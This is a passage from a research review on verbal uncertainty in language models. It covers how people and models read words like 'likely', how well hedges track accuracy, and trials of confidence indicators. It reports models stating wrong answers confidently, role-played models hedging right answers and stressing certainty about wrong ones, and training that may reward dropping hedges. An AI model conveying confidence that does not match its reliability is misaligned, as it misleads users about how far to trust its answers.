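A positive result is overtrust and a negative one is undertrust. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for a probability of 80% while a human reader assumes about 65%. Whether the reader undertrusts the model, and by how much, depends on how often the model is right. The table assumes that readers have no other information and believe the probability that the word implies to them.

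| Share of "likely" answers that are right | Reader who hears 65% | Reader who hears 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Undertrusts by 15 points | No error |
| 65% | No error | Overtrusts by 15 points |
| 50% | Overtrusts by 15 points | Overtrusts by 30 points |

Teaching readers that the model's "likely" means 80% would help them if the model were right 80% of the time when it used the word, but would double their error if it were right only half the time.

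### The number a model attaches to a word

Kejriwal's example comes from a study in the journal *npj Complexity*. An earlier version, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), compares the probabilities that people and language models assign to 17 phrases. The human numbers came from an online survey of 123 people. The models, which were given the phrases in short passages, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA models and ERNIE-4.0, a model trained mostly on Chinese text. GPT-3.5's numbers differed significantly from people's for 11 phrases and GPT-4's for 12. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* gives the number of phrases that differed in the published study as 13.

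The gaps were largest for words in the middle of each half of the scale.

| Phrase | Gap between GPT-4's median and people's |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0 points |
| Highly likely | 0 |
| Likely | 15 |
| Probable | 10 |
| About even | 0 |
| Unlikely | 10 |
| Little chance | 10 |

A gap between models and people can be statistically significant and still be smaller than the usual disagreement between two people. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* compared the two directly. It gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought it was, with answers in steps of five percentage points. GPT-4 gave the same answer as a randomly chosen person 24% of the time, while individual people did so 18% of the time. Seven of the ten models agreed with the human population significantly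 better than individual people did on average, and eight gave higher numbers to phrases that people consider more certain. On this evidence, a reader's interpretation of "likely" is no further from what GPT-4 means by it than from what a stranger means.

The models did worse when the researchers repeated the test with claims that were plainly true or false, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the models' own information about the claims shouldn't have affected their answers. On average, the six best models gave the same phrase a number 7 points lower when the claim was false, and for "possible" the difference reached nearly 50 points. People's answers shifted much less.

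This could distort an expert's hedge when an AI passes it on. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short passages, each saying that scientists considered a claim "probable". For the passage about human activity causing climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it does. For the one about vaccines causing autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline is closer to the facts, but it would mislead readers about how sure the passage's fictional scientists were.

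### Newer models

All the models in these two studies are now old. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares 19 models, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked 11 expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people, but people also disagree with each other about what that word means.

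The gap between models and people for "likely" seems to have been well below 15 points. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, and people's added up to 85. Both words were higher for the models, so the gap averaged about five points per word. Part of that gap could come from a change in how people understand the words, because the human studies date from long before chatbots.

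The effect of an upward shift depends on the word and the event it describes. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and a patient takes it to mean 20%, "side effects are unlikely" sounds a little too reassuring and "recovery is unlikely" a little too bleak. Whether the patient ends up with a false belief about side effects also depends on how often they happen.

In the results so far, models were given a word and asked for a number, but a chatbot does the reverse when it hedges. The 19-model study therefore also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Mistral-7B, a small model, was off by 27 points, which is slightly worse than the error of about 25 it would have had by always answering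 50. The leading models apparently use the same scale when they choose a word as when they interpret one.

Choosing a word is harder when the model has to work out the probability first. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one with a phrase like "is likely to be" or "is maybe". In one example, 12 of 20 specimen heights were below 99, and GPT-4 had to describe how likely the next was to be below 99 too. It did better than chance on all four of the study's measures of consistency, but usually fell well short of a perfect score. A chatbot answering an ordinary question has no such list to work from.

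### Internal confidence when a model hedges

A model might assign 80% to "likely" in a vocabulary test, then use the word whenever it answers medical questions, however stable its answers are. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether their hedges match their internal confidence. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence, they generated more answers to the same question and measured internal confidence as the share that did not contradict the sentence, so eight out of ten meant 80%. They then averaged the internal confidence of all sentences containing a given hedge, such as "I think".

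This test is lenient because models can pass it without using words as people do. A model could pass, for example, by consistently using "perhaps" when its answers were highly stable.

The models used hedges fairly consistently within one set of questions and less consistently across sets. If someone worked out what each of GPT-5's hedges meant from one set, their estimates of its internal confidence would be off by an average of 11 points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on a different kind. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all went with similar levels of confidence, which makes small errors easier to get. The standard deviation of those levels was only 8% of their average, so if the average were 80%, the phrases would typically differ from it by about 6 points.

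Most of the information came from whether a model hedged at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked its phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next when plain statements were included (a correlation of 0.86), but the correlation fell to 0.39 without them. For a larger Qwen model from Alibaba, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers may therefore see fine distinctions between such a model's "probably" and its "I believe" that don't exist.

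A model can also have low internal confidence without expressing any doubt. For example, the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments named three different animals for the same pirate ship without hedging. High internal confidence does not make an answer right, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times.

### How often hedged answers are right

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often models' answers were right when they used a particular expression of confidence. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, questions from seven sets covering subjects such as medicine, law and arithmetic, and told them to include one such expression in each answer.

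These accuracy rates predicted accuracy on new questions with an average error of 8 points within the same set of questions and 18 points on the other sets. For GPT-4o, the errors were 9 and 12 points, so its phrases predicted accuracy better than most models' only when the kind of question changed. The ranking of phrases could also change between sets. A phrase that went with more accurate answers than another on medical questions might go with less accurate ones on legal questions. A phrase's accuracy tended to follow the model's overall accuracy on that set, with an average correlation of 0.76, so answers marked "fairly certain" were less often correct on hard questions than on easy ones.

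*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a test in which commercial models answered the same 250 trivia questions in various roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. How well a model's wording matched its accuracy varied drastically with the role. Across the roles and subjects tested, results ranged from a perfect match to the reverse, with models hedging right answers and stressing their certainty about wrong ones.

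Those studies asked models for expressions of confidence or gave them roles to play. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports how models hedged without being asked, including on some questions that lacked essential context. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

These are the quantities that the odds formula needs. The rates imply that about 56% of all the answers were right, which is odds of 1.25 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a hedge is 11.1 / 24.7 = 0.45, so:

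odds after a hedge = 1.25 × 0.45 = 0.56, or a 36% chance of being right

A reader who takes these models' hedges to mean a 65% chance of being correct would overestimate their accuracy by 29 points. Some hedges are weaker than "likely", though, and a reader who takes "I'm not sure, but" to mean 40% would be close to the actual accuracy.

The unhedged answers are a bigger problem, because they include three-quarters of the wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, someone could tell from the wording which was which only 56% of the time. When a question left out who or what it was about, so that a model had to guess, models hedged 27% of their wrong answers, compared with 22% for complete questions. The difference isn't significant.

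Training may explain some of this. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews evidence that the systems that score answers during training, which learn from human preferences, give plain statements higher scores than hedged ones. Training on those scores could lead a model to leave out hedges regardless of whether its answers are right.

### Readers in seven languages

The reader's 65% is also approximate. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, recruited ten people for each of seven languages and showed them answers that GPT-5 mini had written with different degrees of confidence. For each answer, participants gave a lower and an upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think it was right. This is attributed confidence, and the range averaged more than 20 points wide in every language.

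| Language | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 47% | 69% |
| Chinese | 41% | 66% |
| English | 39% | 61% |
| Japanese | 34% | 60% |

The middle of the Italian range is 11 points above the middle of the Japanese one. If a model were equally accurate in both languages, the same level of hedging could lead to overtrust in Italy and undertrust in Japan. However, the answers weren't translations of each other, so GPT-5 mini may have chosen stronger phrases in Italian. The number a model attaches to a phrase can also change with the language. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" moved by 40 points when Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese.

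Terranova and colleagues then tested 23 small and medium-sized models on 1,000 questions in each language and compared several signs of confidence with accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that a model assigned internally to its chosen option predicted accuracy best, followed by hedges and then by percentages that the model stated in words. Some models expressed less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time. So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about accuracy that their wording only partly conveyed.

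In a smaller test without answer options, the internal probabilities were no longer more accurate than the hedges, and both were far from the models' actual accuracy. English answers were significantly better calibrated than those in every other language except French. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so leading chatbots may do better.

### When different readings are justified

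A listener should read an AI's hedge differently from an expert's if the AI's hedged answers are right more or less often than the expert's. A difference in the probabilities they attach to the hedge isn't enough. If "likely" corresponds to 65% for a doctor and 80% for a model, but 70% of each one's "likely" answers are right, a patient should believe them equally.

None of these studies measured how often doctors or forecasters are right when they say "likely", so the comparison between models and people is still incomplete. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) covers the phrases radiologists use, and treats each one as a range of probabilities because radiologists interpret them differently. "Maybe" and "exactly equal probability" can both centre on 50%, but "maybe" covers a wider range. These ranges describe what the phrases mean to radiologists, not how often their diagnoses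 are right.

To see how much the missing figures matter, suppose the invented expert who hedges 15% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones is right 56% of the time overall, like the models in *Wrong with Confidence*.

| | Right after a plain statement | Right after a hedge | Drop a hedge should cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, with measured rates | 60% | 36% | 24 points |
| Expert, with invented rates | 73% | 24% | 49 points |

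A listener who applied the expert's rates to both sources would undertrust the models' hedged answers by 12 points and overtrust their plain ones by 13. The correct interaction here is 24 − 49 = −25 points, so if an experiment found no difference in how people read the two sources, people would be misreading at least one of them. If the expert hedged as the models do, people would be right to read both the same way.

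Real figures for experts would have to come from the same questions the AI answered. Specialists tend to see difficult cases, so comparing their "likely" with a chatbot's "likely" about common colds would mostly measure how hard the cases were. A hospital could compare the two fairly by having radiologists and a model describe the same scans, then checking both against later biopsies.

Even then, the answer would apply to one model and one kind of question. People differ in what they mean by "possible", but according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, each person tends to use such words consistently, so a patient who has seen the same doctor for years can learn how much to trust that doctor's "probably". Patients can learn this about a chatbot too, and the trivia experiments with Marvin suggest that people try, but what they learn may not apply to other subjects. Someone who has found that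 a chatbot's "likely" is usually right about minor illnesses has little reason to expect the same when they ask it about their lease.

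## Trials of ways for a model to signal its reliability

People may not be able to apply what they have learned about a chatbot's "likely" in one subject to another, so developers have a reason to look for clearer signals. Researchers have tried several, including percentages, highlighting, disclaimers and hedges matched to the model's internal confidence. The trials in this section can show whether a signal helps people who get their advice from an AI, but not whether people read an AI's signals differently from a person's, because none of them included a human expert.

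### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

A good signal helps people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Lowering trust isn't enough, because people who trust an AI less may also reject its right answers. The table compares three hypothetical versions of an AI that gives 100 answers, 80 of them right.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
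|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Warning on every answer | 56 | 11 | 65 |
| Hedges mostly on wrong answers | 70 | 7 | 83 |

With the warning, people accept five fewer wrong answers but also reject 16 more right ones, which a researcher who looked only at wrong answers would miss. The warning is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one (16 / 5 = 3.2). That may be true for questions about drug doses, but probably not for film trivia.

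### A disclaimer, highlighting and a missing answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both kinds of decision in a trial with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They gave their own answer first, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The LSAT advice was right half the time.

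One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that asked them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group read advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers LSAT questions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
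|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the share of right advice people accepted divided by the share of wrong advice they accepted. A ratio of 1 means people followed right and wrong advice equally often.

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both made people significantly more likely to reject wrong advice, but neither significantly improved the ratio. Even a better ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions. Highlighting lowered acceptance of right advice by 14 points (not significant) and raised rejection of wrong advice by 18 points. On those figures, it helps only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. That threshold is almost the same as the one for general hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. If the AI were right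 in 90% of disagreements and people behaved the same way, they would make good decisions 64% of the time with plain advice and 53% with highlighting.

The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio on the LSAT task (p = 0.04). This is surprising, because a disclaimer on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. It may have worked by prompting people to check, since they can test an LSAT argument by rereading the passage. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio on the bean-estimation task, where people couldn't check by counting because some beans in the photograph were hidden. It did lower the share of harmful estimates that people adopted in full on that task, from 32% to 21% (p = 0.02).

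The result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times, because they used three definitions of reliance for the beans, and did not correct for the number of tests. This was the only significant improvement. The tests also seem to have been one-sided, since two identical acceptance rates produced a p-value of 0.5, where a two-sided test would give about 1. Even if the effect is real, people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes, as Bo and colleagues point out.

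In the bean task, when the answer was left out, people had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves. The share who moved toward helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored harmful advice rose from 15% to 43%. Many people apparently preferred to keep their own guess rather than do the arithmetic.

People's confidence generally didn't help them spot these mistakes. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. But when people in the disclaimer group switched to the AI's answer, their confidence rose less if that answer was wrong than if it was right (p = 0.04).

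### Hedges matched to internal confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers. In the main experiments, 301 Americans each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers calculated internal confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. For the trivia, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

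They compared readers and models on two measures. For calibration, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

If readers rate their confidence at 90% for a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random ratings score 0.5.

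| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibration error (lower is better)* | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| *Discrimination (higher is better)* | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
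| Readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers given the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

A second set of participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, readers' estimates rose with each step up in confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' discrimination improved enough to close between a third and two-thirds of the gap.

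People also had more confidence in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in answers with short ones (34 words), and they had the least confidence in answers with no explanation. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (discrimination of 0.54) than with bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is A" (0.57). A long explanation may therefore offset part of a chatbot's hedge.

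No participant used a system whose wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers varied the wording regardless of that confidence, then kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match up to an internal confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that. They chose these cut-offs to get the best results on the same two measures, which makes the results look better than they should. But the average across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was still better than the default, with a discrimination of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203.

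A real system might do better than this simulation, because its users could learn that its hedges were informative. It might also do worse on everyday questions, because a model that is nearly always confident has fewer doubtful answers to flag. The researchers selected questions so that low internal confidence was as common as high. As a result, GPT-4o answered 63% of them correctly, compared with 85% in the larger set they came from.

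Although matched wording improved people's beliefs about the model's reliability, it did not make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better alternative. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, which may be why hedges improved their answers.

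### Confidence labels, percentages and sources

A developer can also put the signal next to the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw no indicator, and some saw only icons for the chatbot's sources. The rest saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase accompanied by source icons.

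People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and people who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right and wrong answers happened to get the same two ratings, 3.77 and 3.62. The two effects did not significantly interact. If they add together, an indicator that always showed high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones would roughly double the gap between right and wrong answers, from 0.15 to 0.3 points, which is still only about a third of a standard deviation.

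Once the researchers told people whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed between the types of indicator. It was nearly two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This suggests that an indicator has little influence on trust compared with the chatbot's accuracy. It isn't evidence against the indicators, because people don't need one once they know whether the answer is right.

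Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, though some of the difference may be because trust started higher in the high-confidence group. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be safer, because a confident mistake seems to damage trust more than a hesitant right answer. But a cautious indicator would also label more right answers "low confidence". The experiment asked people for ratings rather than decisions, so it didn't measure whether they would reject those answers.

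Earlier interviews suggest a possible reason for the indicators' small effects. The researchers asked eight people, all under 30, what an AI's confidence meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, and a follow-up survey of 1,000 AI users did not include the question. Of the survey respondents, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, but asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways respondents checked its answers.

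The evidence so far suggests that explaining an AI's confidence may not help people who don't know what it means. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict and no explanation in an experiment with about 200 people. People's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and neither this nor their self-reported reliance differed significantly. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, so they took in the certainty even though the explanations made no difference.

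A model can also signal its limits by declining to answer. If it declines when it is likely to be wrong, its other answers deserve more belief, just as an unhedged statement does from a speaker who often hedges. People don't seem to draw that conclusion. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no sign that people thought an AI was more confident in its definite answers if it sometimes declined to answer. This result concerns how confident people thought the AI was, so they might still have believed its answers more.

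### Saying why the model is unsure

An estate agent may give a wide price range because prices in the area vary unpredictably, or because she has never sold a house like this one. If prices are unpredictable, the buyer's own guess is unreliable too, so the agent's may still be the best available. If she lacks experience with such houses, a buyer who knows the area may make a better estimate than she does.

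Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people make this distinction when the adviser is an AI. In their first experiment, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw the AI's price range and could then revise their estimates. Half learned that the uncertainty came from variation in the data, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. The wider the range, the less weight people gave the advice. The drop looked steeper for gaps in knowledge, as it should, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

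In the second experiment, with 80 other people, half saw only a range. The other half also saw a rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". In that group, the average weight on advice was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. People completely ignored the most uncertain advice in at least half of their responses. Again, the kind of uncertainty made no significant difference. Adding the ratings did not significantly change the average weight (0.45, versus 0.48 for the range alone), although people who saw the ratings rejected highly uncertain advice outright more often.

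Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with help from an AI. People relied on the AI less when its advice showed uncertainty, whether from randomness in the data or from gaps in the model's knowledge, than when it showed none. Randomness reduced reliance more than gaps in knowledge did. If the estate agent example is a fair guide, gaps in knowledge should have reduced it more. People may conclude that a prediction about something random isn't worth much and forget that the same is true of their own predictions.

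The two studies may not conflict, because Holstein and colleagues had only 40 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also didn't examine whether people were right to rely less. In their first experiment, wide ranges did deserve less weight, because the researchers set the middle of each range off the true price by three-quarters of the stated margin. But whether a person gained by ignoring a poor estimate depended on how good their own guess was.

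### Human-like hedges or numbers

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues for an AI that hedges roughly as people do. People use hedges, among other cues, to judge how far to trust what they hear, and a chatbot that rarely hedges deprives them of that cue. In a test by the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time when asked to identify news articles from excerpts, but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

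Words also suit questions for which nobody has a precise probability. A number can seem more precise than it is, since listeners tend to hear "50%" as round but "52%" as exact. People who are uncomfortable with numbers may misread both kinds of figure.

Numbers may suit listeners better than words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews evidence that people prefer to give uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. A number would also prevent a reader from taking "likely" to mean 65% when the model uses it for 80%. The more an AI's hedges sound like a person's, the more readily listeners may look for human motives behind them, such as tact. A label or coloured bar outside the text might discourage that, but this is a guess, and listeners can suspect politeness even in a doctor's percentages.

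In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared how well confidence expressed in words and in numbers tracks a model's accuracy. They trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences, then used it to convert models' hedges into confidence scores. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions.

| | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
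|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibration error (lower is better)* | | | |
| Hedges it used unprompted | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Numerical confidence score | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| *Discrimination (higher is better)* | | | |
| Hedges it used unprompted | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Hedges when told to hedge if unsure | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Numerical confidence score | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

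Telling the model to hedge when unsure improved its hedges on every measure. On NQ-Open and PopQA, its numerical confidence ratings were further from its actual accuracy than these hedges were, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better. That may make the ratings more useful to a developer, because a program can rescale them if they are consistently too high, but no one can recover a distinction that the wording didn't make.

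These figures describe what a model expresses, and readers may not use all of it. The closest test with readers is Warren and colleagues' experiment, which compared percentages, labels and phrases. The effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, but the phrases came with source icons, so format wasn't the only difference.

### Rules that developers set for their models

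A developer's rules can make hedges less informative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 edition), which describes how the company wanted its models to behave, includes protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. This gives readers some reason to suspect that an AI's caution serves the company, although the goal is not an instruction to hedge.

A rule can also cause trouble when its purpose is to protect the user. One example is the rule in *SpecEval* that a model should hedge more explicitly when the stakes are high. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and normally hedges 15% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so that half of its hedged answers are right. On medical questions, the rule leads it to hedge 45% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is the same, but now:

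odds after a hedge = 4 × 0.45 / 0.75 = 2.4, or a 71% chance of being right

A reader who had learned from everyday questions that hedged answers are right half the time would underestimate the accuracy of hedged medical answers by 21 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.) The model could avoid this by hedging only according to how likely its answer is to be right and mentioning the stakes separately, as in "This is very likely right, but check the dose with a pharmacist, because a mistake could be dangerous."

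### Which design advice has been tested

That suggestion is an inference, as is much of the design advice in this field. The table separates what researchers have measured from what a developer would have to assume.

| Advice | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Match hedges to internal confidence | Readers' beliefs improve in a simulation | People who use such a system make better decisions |
| Keep doubtful answers short | Longer explanations raise belief without improving discrimination | Shorter ones lead people to reject more wrong answers |
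| Ask people to verify every answer | A better ratio of right to wrong advice accepted on two LSAT questions, but not with the beans | The benefit lasts after people have seen the request many times |
| Explain what "confidence" means | A few people interpret it in conflicting ways | A definition would change what they do |
| Say why the model is unsure | Reliance falls, with conflicting results on which reason matters more | People rely less when they should |
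| Use numbers instead of words | One model's numbers often discriminate better than its hedges | Readers make use of the difference |

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* comes closest to filling the first gap, because it measured which answers people accepted. The hedges it tested clearly helped only when the researchers, rather than the AI, decided where to put them, so the quality of the AI's internal signal may limit how much any wording can help.

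The advice that an AI should hedge more strongly or more weakly than a human expert is also untested. It assumes that people read the two differently. If they don't, following it would make a well-calibrated model misleading. A trial could show people the same hedged answers, labeled as coming from an AI or an expert, and count how many right and wrong answers they accept from each. If the counts were similar, wording that works for an expert should work for an AI with the same accuracy and hedging habits.
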